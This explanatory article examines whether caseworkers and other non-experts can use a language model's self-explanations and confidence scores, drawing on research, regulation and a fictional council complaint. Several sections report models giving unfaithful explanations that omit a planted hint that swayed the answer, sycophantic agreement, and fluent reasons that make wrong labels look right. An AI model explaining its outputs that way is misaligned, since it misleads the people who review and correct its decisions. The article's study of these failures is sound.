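# Can non-experts interpret a model's own explanations and confidence scores?

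## What the label, the explanation and the confidence score are

Text classification means sorting pieces of text into a fixed set of categories. For example, an organisation might sort emails into spam and not spam, letters by subject, or complaints by urgency. Until recently, this usually required specialists to train a program on a large set of hand-sorted examples. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it from written instructions. Because the model produces text, it can also give a short explanation of why it chose the category and a number that indicates how likely the choice is to be right. Both are common additions, and the people who read them are often caseworkers, clerks or managers with no technical training. A model can easily supply them, but it is much less clear whether they help these readers understand and check the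 classification.

### One record and its readers

Consider a council with 1,000 complaints to sort into "urgent" and "not urgent". It passes each complaint to a language model and instructs the model to return a category, a reason and a percentage. One of the results looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Complaint | The heating in my mother's flat has been off since Friday. She is 81. I have rung three times and nobody has called back. |
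| Label | Urgent |
| Explanation | An elderly resident has been without heating for several days, which puts her health at risk. |
| Confidence | 90% |

The council is fictional, but real systems return similar output. The Data Science Campus, a unit of the UK's Office for National Statistics, built a prototype that assigns industry codes to people's descriptions of their work. One record in its *SIC classifier*, for an anaesthetist, contains the code for "Hospital activities", a likelihood of 0.9, a runner-up code at 0.1, and a sentence of reasoning about the employer's main activity. A student project at Imperial College London, which Karshenas describes in *Computer says yes*, is closer to the council's problem. The students used a language model to summarise complaints to a council, route them to departments and give each an urgency level. They had no clean council data and tested the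 system on AI-generated complaints. The reliability of the summaries and urgency levels remained a main barrier to real use.

The *label* is the category the model assigns, such as "urgent". The *explanation field* is a required part of the output in which the model states in words why it chose the label. A *self-explanation* is any account a model gives of its own output, true or not. A *confidence score* is a number or grade that accompanies a label and is meant to show how likely the label is to be right. Some output fields are named like explanations but don't contain one. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a scanner over about 25,000 letters a day to find people who may need urgent help, and DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* lists a "rationale" among the scanner's outputs. That rationale is one of a set of prescribed themes, such as mental health or financial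 hardship, so it works as a second label.

Three kinds of people might read the council's record. A caseworker handling the heating complaint must decide whether to send someone today. A manager looking at all 1,000 rows wants to know how many labels staff should check by hand, and which ones. The complainant probably cares only if the label is "not urgent", and then wants grounds to contest it. All of them count as *non-experts* here because they have no training in machine learning or statistics, but they may still know the subject very well. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a doctor can spot flawed reasoning in a medical explanation whose terminology would impress a layperson. An experienced housing officer can likewise spot flawed reasoning about boilers and vulnerable tenants, but doesn't have the same expertise in interpreting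 percentages.

### How a language model writes the three fields

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, usually a highly probable one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

For the heating complaint, the text so far consists of the council's instructions, the complaint itself and the heading "Label". Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 93% and "not" a probability of 6%, and outputs "urgent". It then generates "An", "elderly", "resident" and so on, each token fitting the text before it, which now includes the label. After the heading "Confidence", it computes probabilities for the possible numbers, and "90" is the most probable. The 93% is the probability the model computed for the label, while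 the 90% is text it generated in the same way as the word "resident".

So it would be a mistake to treat the explanation or the written score as an instrument reading. A thermometer's design guarantees that its reading depends on the temperature, but nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the sentence about an elderly resident depends on whatever led to "urgent". Herrewijnen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the model generates its self-explanation through the same process as its prediction and has no access to information about that process. The order of the record also matters, because whatever the model has already written becomes part of the input for what follows. *Ticket routing*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes a template for sorting customer messages that puts the reasoning before the label.

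The written number does not seem to be arbitrary. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, while it rated its confidence in answers to trivia questions. A signal related to confidence appeared just after the answer, before the model began writing its rating. When the researchers copied this internal state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the written rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also accounted for variation in the ratings that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not explain. The researchers disclose that they work for the company that develops Gemma. Their main experiments used short factual answers with no written reasoning, a very different task from handling a complaint about a boiler.

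Researchers disagree about what to call such an ability. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports the view that systems which generate text piece by piece have no real knowledge of themselves and only reproduce patterns from their training data. It also finds that models partly succeed at judging their own answers, with substantial gaps. An internal signal about the quality of an answer could make the 90% score informative to the council without making the explanation true, because the signal would reflect how good an answer "urgent" is, not what caused the model to choose it.

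### Three sources of a confidence score

The confidence score beside "urgent" can come from three different kinds of procedure. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for medical consultations and sorts them into the same three kinds.

**Token probability** is the probability that the model computes internally for the word or symbol it outputs, the 93% in the example. It does not appear in the text, so the council's software has to get it from the system that runs the model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier at Meta that returns reasoning, a label and the probability of that label for each item. An item counts as a violation of the rules if the probability reaches a threshold, which the operators set on test data according to how they weigh missed violations against false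 alarms. A council that feared missing an emergency could likewise treat a complaint as urgent whenever the probability of "urgent" reached 30%.

Even this direct-looking method has complications. "Not urgent" takes at least two tokens. The usual way to combine their probabilities, given in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), is to multiply them, each computed given the tokens before it, and take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, so that longer answers do not score lower just for being long. If "not" has a probability of 64% and "urgent" then follows with near certainty, the product is about 64% and the length-adjusted score is its square root, about 80%. Written reasoning creates another difficulty. Liu and colleagues found that after the model had reasoned to a conclusion, the label's probability clustered near 0 or 1, because the conclusion was often already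 in the text. They therefore generated several lines of reasoning for each item and averaged the probabilities.

A variant called P(True) asks the model whether an existing label is correct. For example, a prompt in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) presents an excerpt from a film review and an annotator's choice of sentiment, and allows only "True" or "False" as a reply. The score is the probability of the token "True". Both versions require access to token probabilities, which most deployed models do not expose, according to Kumaran and colleagues. A high token probability also does not guarantee that an answer is true. *Certainty robustness* (2026) notes that it reflects what sounds plausible given the training data.

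**Verbalised confidence** is a score that the model writes as text when prompted for one. It is popular largely because it needs no special access. A research prompt in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) requires a label, probabilities between 0 and 1, and an explanation of at most 60 words, all in one reply. The score can also be a word. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), a prompt for sorting public comments on a proposed regulation requires a rating of High, Medium or Low, and specifies that confidence "reflects evidence in the text, not internal certainty". A "High" from that system means that the commenter's position is clear. A manager could misread it as meaning that the label is almost certainly right.

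The wording of the request also affects the score. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held a set of answers fixed and used equivalent prompts to ask two model families again for their confidence. Scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which was enough to reverse between 4% and 9% of the decisions with a cut-off at 0.8. The study covered only 100 questions. Written scores also tend to be coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) cites a finding by Dai that over 78% of responses on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

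**Agreement among repeated answers** requires the model to classify the same complaint several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the score as the share of answers that match the most frequent one. If ten runs on the heating complaint give "urgent" eight times, the score is 80%. At ten runs per complaint, 1,000 complaints require 10,000 runs. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) justifies the method on the grounds that a confident model should give stable answers, although stability does not guarantee correctness. When Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three further ones, all three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

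So the same complaint could get a score of 93%, 90% or 80%, depending on the procedure, and the caseworker's screen might label any of them simply "Confidence".

### Convincing or true, accurate or well sorted

An employee arrives late and blames the train. The story is convincing, since trains do run late, but in fact he overslept. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, and the train story has plenty of it. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the outcome, and there the story fails. The council's explanation about an elderly resident is plausible. If the model in fact responded to the three unanswered phone calls, and would have written "urgent" for a 30-year-old with the same history, the explanation is not faithful. (Usage varies: Liu and colleagues, for instance, use "faithfulness" for how well a model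 follows its instructions.)

The distinction has been central to work on self-explanations since at least *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which warned that demand for user-friendly explanations may make them more plausible but less faithful. Human rating, a common form of quality control, cannot detect the difference. Anthropic's guide proposes an "explainability score", in which people rate explanations for quality and relevance, for example from 1 to 5 with a target average of 4. A rater can give the sentence about the elderly resident a 5 without knowing what produced the label. A faithful explanation also doesn't guarantee a correct label. If the model wrote "not urgent, because the resident is polite" and politeness really was the cause, the explanation would be faithful but the label would be indefensible, and a caseworker would see at once that something was wrong.

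Confidence scores have a similar pair of qualities. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match the share of labels that are right. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the labels with a score of 80% are right. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones. A teacher who marks every essay ten points too high has poor calibration but good discrimination, because her marks still put the good essays above the bad ones. The reverse is also possible. If 85% of the council's labels are right and every label has a score of 85%, calibration is perfect, but the manager can't use the scores to decide which 150 complaints to check.

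People also use "discrimination" to mean how well a model separates the categories themselves, which is related to separating right labels from wrong ones but not the same. For example, Essex County Council reports a value of 0.9, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, for how well a model tells cases that need urgent action from those that need none.

### What "interpretable to a non-expert" could mean

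When Essex County Council had the firm Faculty improve that model, interviews with the model's users identified accuracy, reliability and explainability as requirements. Explainability can mean several things, and a record can be explainable in one sense but not in another.

One test is *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict the model's output on related inputs, with or without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In the forward version, the observer predicts the output for the input at hand. In the counterfactual version, the observer sees one case in full and predicts the output for an altered one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied the counterfactual version to models' own explanations and allowed for cases where the observer cannot infer anything. For the council, the altered case might be the heating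 complaint with the mother's age removed. A caseworker who has read the explanation would presumably expect "not urgent", or at least a closer call. If the model still returns "urgent", the explanation has misled her.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test with yes/no questions. Participants saw a question and a "robot's" answer, then predicted the robot's answer to a changed version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it. The instructions told them to give the robot's answer rather than their own opinion. This matters because someone who knows the right answer can predict the model's answer without understanding the model. The explanations improved participants' predictions.

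A caseworker may care less about altered complaints than about whether the label in front of her is wrong, so a second test is whether she can detect errors. DWP uses a tool to flag messages from benefit claimants that may signal a risk of harm. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), about 15 of every 100 flags are correct, and the tool catches about four-fifths of the messages that should be flagged. The tool does not use a large language model, according to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier. If 50 of the council's 1,000 complaints were truly urgent, the same rates would give about 260 flags, of which 40 would be correct, and 10 urgent complaints would be labelled "not urgent". A reader who accepts a wrong label shows *overreliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the right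 labels and rejecting the wrong ones, so a caseworker who distrusts every label also fails this test. Plausible explanations could increase overreliance. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) warn that convincing but wrong explanations can produce unsupported confidence in the model.

The most demanding test is whether people make better decisions with the explanation and confidence score than without them. Herrewijnen and colleagues call an explanation *actionable* if it helps people make informed decisions and act on them, and they regard faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient for this. The result of the test depends heavily on what else people can see. The students at Imperial kept the full complaint easy to open from the summary, and DWP staff can call up the original letter. A caseworker with the heating complaint on her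 screen can already see that the tenant is 81 and cold. To pass, the explanation and score must help her decide better than she would from the complaint and the label alone, or equally well in less time.

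## Three views on whether the added fields help

The council has to decide whether to show its caseworkers the explanation and the percentage, since its software could instead show only the label beside the complaint. Some researchers and consumer advocates want organisations to give reasons routinely, and the same argument applies to scores. Others consider both fields a hazard. A third group would keep them only where they help someone act.

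### The case for requiring both fields

Content moderation, or deciding which posts break a platform's rules, resembles the council's task on a much larger scale. Moderators receive more cases than they can read carefully and must apply complicated rules consistently. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys how platforms use language models in this work, from producing labelled examples to auditing the finished system. When a post reaches a human reviewer, the model summarises long evidence, such as a video transcript or a comment thread, and drafts an explanation of the decision that refers to the platform's policy. According to the survey, this makes enforcement more consistent and more transparent to users who appeal.

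With only a label, the reviewer has to work out which rule the post might break. A drafted reason points to a rule and a feature of the post, and she can check both. Similarly, the explanation for the heating complaint contains three facts (an elderly resident, no heating, several days), which a caseworker can compare with the complaint in a few seconds. If the complaint were about a dripping tap, she would notice. This check works even if the explanation is not faithful, because she is testing whether the stated facts are true and whether they justify the label.

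BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who get no insight into how a system reached a decision cannot tell whether it was justified, detect errors or discrimination, or challenge an unfair outcome. If the council told the daughter it had labelled the heating complaint "not urgent" because "the fault was reported today", she could reply that the heating has been off since Friday, instead of only repeating that she disagrees.

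Users of the large platforms filed 165 million appeals through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and 30% of them, or roughly 50 million, led to a reversal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026). These figures don't measure whether the stated reasons made the difference. Someone can object to the removal of a photograph without reading any explanation, and people presumably appeal most often when they think they will win.

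The argument for the confidence score is that it helps staff find more errors in the same amount of time. Suppose 150 of the council's 1,000 labels are wrong and staff can check 200. If they pick the 200 at random, they will find about 30 errors. If they check the 200 labels with the lowest scores and half of those are wrong, they will find 100. Platforms already divide work in a similar way. Kath and colleagues describe systems in which small, fast models handle most posts and a slower language model handles grey areas, such as sarcasm. Human review is even slower and more expensive. The gain depends entirely on how well the scores separate wrong labels from correct ones.

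### Legal duties to give reasons

Supporters can also point to the EU's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's eligibility for public benefits or their creditworthiness. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the *provider* and the one that uses it the *deployer*. Platforms and lenders have separate duties.

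| Provision | Who owes it to whom | What it demands | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | A system whose output deployers can interpret, with instructions on its accuracy and limits | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, for the staff who oversee the system | The means to interpret output correctly, stay aware of over-reliance and override the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
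| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | The role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with a complication |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting service to the user whose content it restricts | The rule, why the content breaks it, and the use of automated means | Already applies |
| US Regulation B | Lender to the applicant it refuses | The specific principal reasons | Already applies |

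The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, postpones Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless a system's design changes significantly before then. Sorting heating complaints may not count as high-risk, but a council in an EU country that used the same software to decide on benefits would need to take these dates into account.

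Article 13 mainly covers the information that comes with a system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions for use that include the accuracy found in testing, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where applicable, the information deployers need to interpret the output. An explanation field would not meet this requirement. For a confidence score, the instructions would presumably have to describe the procedure that produces the number and give how often labels with a score of 90% were correct. Someone has to measure that rate by testing, because the model can't establish it by generating more text.

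Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system be able to interpret its output correctly, using the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or reverse it. An explanation field might be one of those tools. However, the same paragraph also requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the provider's duty under this clause as enabling awareness, but a caseworker can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. An explanation that made caseworkers more trusting could therefore help with one part of Article 14 and work against another.

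Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, an affected person has the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that rest on the output of most Annex III systems, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The model's sentence about an elderly resident does not describe the system's role, such as whether a caseworker reviewed the label or the label alone settled the matter. It could help explain the main elements, but only if the council decided on those grounds. If a caseworker overruled the model, or agreed with it for a different reason, the council must give the complainant the caseworker's reason.

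The Omnibus defers three sections of Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the deferred sections. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right doesn't apply before then.

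Among legal duties to explain decisions, a model's self-explanation comes closest to meeting the one for content moderation. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, as the European Commission summarises it, a hosting service that removes or restricts content must send the user a statement of reasons. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the statement must refer to the legal or contractual ground, explain why the content falls under it, and disclose where applicable how the service used automated means. The explanation of why the content falls under the ground is a justification. If a post breaks the rule on harassment, a sentence that identifies the rule and the offending words could provide that justification, regardless of how the model reached its decision. The service itself would have to add the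 disclosure about automation. Machine-written reasons are attractive because of the volume required. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts about 3.8 billion statements in 180 days, or some 21 million a day.

American credit law is stricter about causes. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, so a confidence score alone would not be enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A model that sorts applications into "accept" and "refuse" might explain a refusal with "income too low for the amount requested". If a gap in the applicant's address history actually caused the refusal,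 a notice citing her income would be wrong even if her income was too low. Because a plausible explanation is not enough, a lender that copied the explanation field into its letters would need separate evidence that the field is faithful.

The law only partly supports a rule that every label needs an explanation field. It requires organisations to give reasons, and a model's text may help them draft these, but none of the five provisions lets an organisation adopt that text as its reason without checking it.

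### The case that the fields mislead

Suppose the model had labelled the heating complaint "not urgent", with a confidence score of 85%, and written: "The fault affects a single property, the caller reports no injury, and a relative is in contact with the resident." This sounds like a sensible official, and a caseworker who checks it against the complaint will find nothing false. But the explanation omits that the resident is 81 and has had no heating since Friday, and it doesn't prompt the caseworker to look for those facts.

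Critics regard cases like this as a predictable result of how models produce text. Herrewijnen and colleagues, whose own conclusion is more favourable, collect much of the argument. They take from Advait Sarkar's 2024 workshop paper, *Large language models cannot explain themselves*, the point that a model has no information about how it reached the label. They also cite Agarwal, Palod and their co-authors, who say the explanations still sound good because developers optimise models to give coherent and helpful answers. Models also tend towards *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering the user, so readers are more likely to get explanations that match what they already believe. Ordinary prose also feels more transparent than a table of numbers.

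On this view, a model's explanations are dangerous because they can lack a familiar warning sign. When a colleague makes a bad decision, her reasons are often thin or confused, and that alerts others. A language model can write a fluent reason for either label. Ajwani and co-authors use the term *adversarial helpfulness* for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite work by Palta, Fan and others in which people often found explanations persuasive even though the model was wrong. Experiments with readers are needed to measure this effect and to determine whether it outweighs the benefits of having something to check.

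Kath and colleagues broadly favour explanations, but two findings in their survey fit the critics' argument. Meguellati found that models often censor toxic language when they explain why a post is harmful, and so leave out the words that make it harmful. Careful prompts and comparison with human-written explanations reduced the problem. A council could have a similar problem if a complaint contained a crude threat of self-harm and the explanation mentioned only "distress". Zhang found that some older models labelled too few posts as abusive and others too many, consistently across datasets and prompts. A reader who sees one record at a time is unlikely to notice this bias, because each explanation can look reasonable by itself. Someone would have to count the labels and compare them with human judgements to see it.

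Opponents of the score point out that the number depends on the procedure used to produce it, and even on the wording of the request. People know percentages from weather forecasts, where forecasters have a long record of predictions to check against the weather. A caseworker who sees a percentage on a screen may assume it has been checked in a similar way, whether or not it has.

Showing the explanation and the confidence score together may make matters worse, because a caseworker who sees a sensible explanation and a high score could take them as two independent reasons to trust the label. If the same model wrote both in the same reply, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

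Leaving the fields out and having the caseworker read the complaint does not remove overreliance, because people can also accept a bare label without thinking. It also removes the chance to catch crude errors, such as an explanation about a dripping tap attached to a complaint about heating. This approach makes most sense when the original text is short. A caseworker can read the heating complaint in ten seconds, but one with a forty-page file may have little choice except to rely on someone's summary of it.

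### Judging the fields by what readers can do with them

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen and colleagues, accepts much of the critics' evidence but draws a different conclusion. It describes self-explanations as "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". One of the paper's affiliations is the National Police Lab AI of the Netherlands Police, where what staff can safely do with a model's output is a practical question.

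The first argument is that researchers have been measuring the wrong things, or measuring them badly. They often rate plausibility by comparing a model's explanation with one written by a person. But people who agree on a label can have different reasons for it, and on contested subjects such as hate speech, people disagree about the label too. One housing officer might call the heating complaint urgent because of the resident's age, another because nobody has returned three calls. A test that used only one of these reasons as its reference answer would give the other a lower score.

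Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to current faithfulness tests. Most of these tests change the input and check whether the output changes. For example, a researcher would delete "She is 81", run the model again, and count the explanation as unfaithful if the label stayed the same. Herrewijnen and colleagues take three assumptions behind such tests from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg and argue that none holds for language models.

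The same model can give different labels and explanations on two runs with identical input, which complicates the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If the model labels the unedited complaint "urgent" in eight runs out of ten, a switch to "not urgent" after the deletion may be chance.

Another is that a model treats similar inputs similarly if and only if its reasoning is similar. Language models can react to changes in spacing, capital letters and punctuation that no human reader would care about, and removing a comma can change the answer. Deleting "She is 81" changes the punctuation and rhythm of the complaint as well as its content, so the researcher cannot be sure which of these changes the model responded to.

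The last assumption, called linearity, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. In the complaint, the resident's age and the missing heating may each be enough for the model to answer "urgent". Deleting the age would then change nothing, even though the model used it. Models can also fill gaps from general knowledge. Some still judge whether a text is positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a sentiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can also be evidence of unfaithfulness, since an explanation that attributes the answer to a particular word is unlikely to be right if deleting that word leaves the answer unchanged. They add that altered texts can sound unnatural and lead the model to refuse to answer, and that texts written by a model for the test may contain patterns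 the tested model can exploit.

Repetition and a control largely answer the first two objections. The researcher could run three versions of the complaint ten times each: the original, one with "She is 81" reworded, and one without it. If "urgent" appears eight, eight and three times, neither chance nor punctuation is a good explanation for the drop. The paper also recommends that testers account for variation between runs and sensitivity to wording. The objection about linearity is harder to answer. If the missing heating alone was enough for "urgent", no number of repetitions will show that the model also used the age. The researcher would have to delete facts in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the text.

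In place of a verdict on faithfulness alone, the authors propose to judge explanations by whether they are actionable. They describe three uses:

- **Translation.** Technical methods can trace which parts of an input influenced a model, but their output is hard to read. A language model could put it into plain words. Because it might also add or omit causes, the authors want constrained prompts, a fixed output format and a verification step.
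- **Arguments for a human decision.** The model sets out evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to a person. In medicine, it would list what supports and what challenges each candidate diagnosis.
- **Deliberation.** Several models argue for different positions, so that a group considers more than one before it settles.

The second use would change the council's record most. It would remove the label and its single supporting sentence. The caseworker would instead see that the resident's age and the days without heating support "urgent", that the complaint mentions no illness, and that it does not say whether the flat has another heater. She could then ring and ask. This format would make a one-sided explanation like the one for "not urgent" harder to produce, but the model might still omit relevant facts. The format would also slow her down, perhaps too much for 1,000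 complaints a week, and the authors accept that letting the model decide may be preferable in low-stakes cases.

The paper suggests a test for each use. For translation, users would judge whether the text helps them spot errors and decide when to trust, override or refer a case. For decision support, researchers would compare people with and without explanations on accuracy, time, workload and the number of harmful overrides. For deliberation, they would examine whether groups consider a wider range of arguments and avoid settling too early. The paper runs none of these tests, and its authors acknowledge that it includes no implementation or empirical results.

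The proposal also contains a tension. It keeps faithfulness as a condition of actionability, on the grounds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But if the available tests of faithfulness are unsuitable, it is unclear how anyone could show that an explanation meets this condition. The advice to treat explanations as arguments seems to offer a way out. A caseworker can judge the argument "81 and no heating, therefore urgent" from the complaint and her knowledge of housing, regardless of what went on inside the model. But then faithfulness is no longer necessary for that use. It would still matter to an auditor who wants to know why the model treats some tenants differently, or to a lender who must state the factors that actually counted.

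### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about factual questions that researchers can investigate. The table lists the main ones, with the answers that would favour requiring the fields and those that would favour leaving them out.

| Question | Favours requiring the fields | Favours leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation report what produced the label? | Usually, and tests can confirm it | Often not, and readers cannot tell when |
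| Does asking for the fields change the label? | Labels stay as accurate or improve | More labels are wrong |
| Do people judge labels better after reading the explanation? | They reject more wrong labels and keep the right ones | They accept more wrong labels |
| Do the scores separate right labels from wrong ones? | Errors cluster at low scores | Errors score as high as correct labels |
| How do people without training read the score? | They check low scores and stay alert at high ones | They take a high score as permission to stop reading |
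| Can training correct misreadings? | Short training works and lasts | Readers soon return to old habits |

Mixed answers would favour judging the fields by their use. An explanation might help an experienced housing officer but mislead a new clerk, and a score might be good enough to rank 1,000 complaints for checking but useless for deciding a single complaint. The council could then show the score to the manager but not the caseworker. On this view, the questions about readers matter most, and a good result on faithfulness would not settle them. Evidence that people decide better with explanations that fail careful faithfulness tests would also support this view, and would count against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that faithfulness is a necessary condition.

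Part of BEUC's argument does not depend on any of these answers. The council may owe a reason to someone who loses a benefit or waits a week without heating, even if giving reasons does not make any decision more accurate. It can meet that obligation with a reason that a member of staff has checked and is prepared to defend.

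## Does the explanation report what produced the label?

Nobody can look up why a language model chose "urgent", because the calculation involves billions of numbers and none is labelled with a reason such as "elderly resident". Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, usually by changing the input and comparing the result with what the explanation led them to expect. Different versions of this test lead to noticeably different conclusions.

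### Planting a hint

One way to test an explanation is to change the model's answer deliberately and check whether the explanation mentions what changed it. Suppose a model picks C on a multiple-choice question, but reliably picks B once the researcher adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The hint caused the change, so a faithful explanation has to mention the professor. An explanation that justifies B only on the facts is unfaithful, even if every fact in it is true. For the council, the added line might be "My neighbour works for you and says this can wait". If that line changed the heating complaint's label to "not urgent" and the explanation mentioned only that the fault affects a single flat, the caseworker would not learn the real cause.

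In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They found that a model's written reasoning could omit the cue that had influenced its answer and give other grounds for a wrong answer. In 2025, Chua and Evans, and separately Chen, Benton and colleagues, applied the design to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

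The test works only if the planted hint influences the model's answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) says that newer models increasingly ignore such hints, which leaves no influence for their explanations to report. The paper calls this the vanishing signal problem. It cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

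More recent work also uses planted hints to train models. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to mention a hint only when it had mattered. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method produced a gain of 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. The council's complaints are much more like the ordinary questions, so a model that has learned to mention a Stanford professor may still give a wrong account of why it labelled a complaint about a boiler.

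### Changing a feature that is already there

A researcher can also edit something already in the input instead of adding a hint. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with software that runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests each one by editing the prompt.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program to a user. The program's function randomNum(max, min) returns a random whole number. Given 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused most of the errors. If Gemma had attributed its mistake to an arithmetic slip, the explanation would have been plausible, but readers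 would not have expected renaming the inputs to fix it.

Collecting thirty responses per version largely answers the objection that a single changed answer may be due to chance. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with a top model as the investigator and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one, so the council could afford to investigate a few disputed labels every month. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the resulting explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, so they score only the measured effect of each edit.

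Some model behaviour has no explanation that a reader could use. The researchers filtered out cases such as a generated story whose main character changed from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial rewording of the prompt. The label on a borderline complaint might flip between "urgent" and "not urgent" for equally trivial reasons, and an explanation that cited the resident's circumstances would then make the label seem better founded than it was.

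### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues use simulatability to measure faithfulness, on the grounds that a faithful explanation should make the model easier to predict. Their test has four steps:

1. A model reads a short description, for example of a patient, answers a yes/no question such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second description from the same dataset that differs in no more than two features, such as age and cholesterol.
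3. Another model, the *predictor*, sees the first case, the answer to it and the second case. It predicts how the first model will answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, and the researchers check both predictions.

They call their measure *normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG:

**NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)**

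Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it. They gained 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.30. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same score, because it is a gain of 3 points out of a possible 10. A score of 1 means predictors who read the explanations make no mistakes, 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative score means predictors do worse with them.

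The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets concern heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees who may resign, incomes, and responses to a bank's marketing. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models served as predictors. On average, the explanations of all 18 models helped. The NSG ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, and these five models show the spread:

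| Model | Correct predictions without explanation | Correct predictions with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 |

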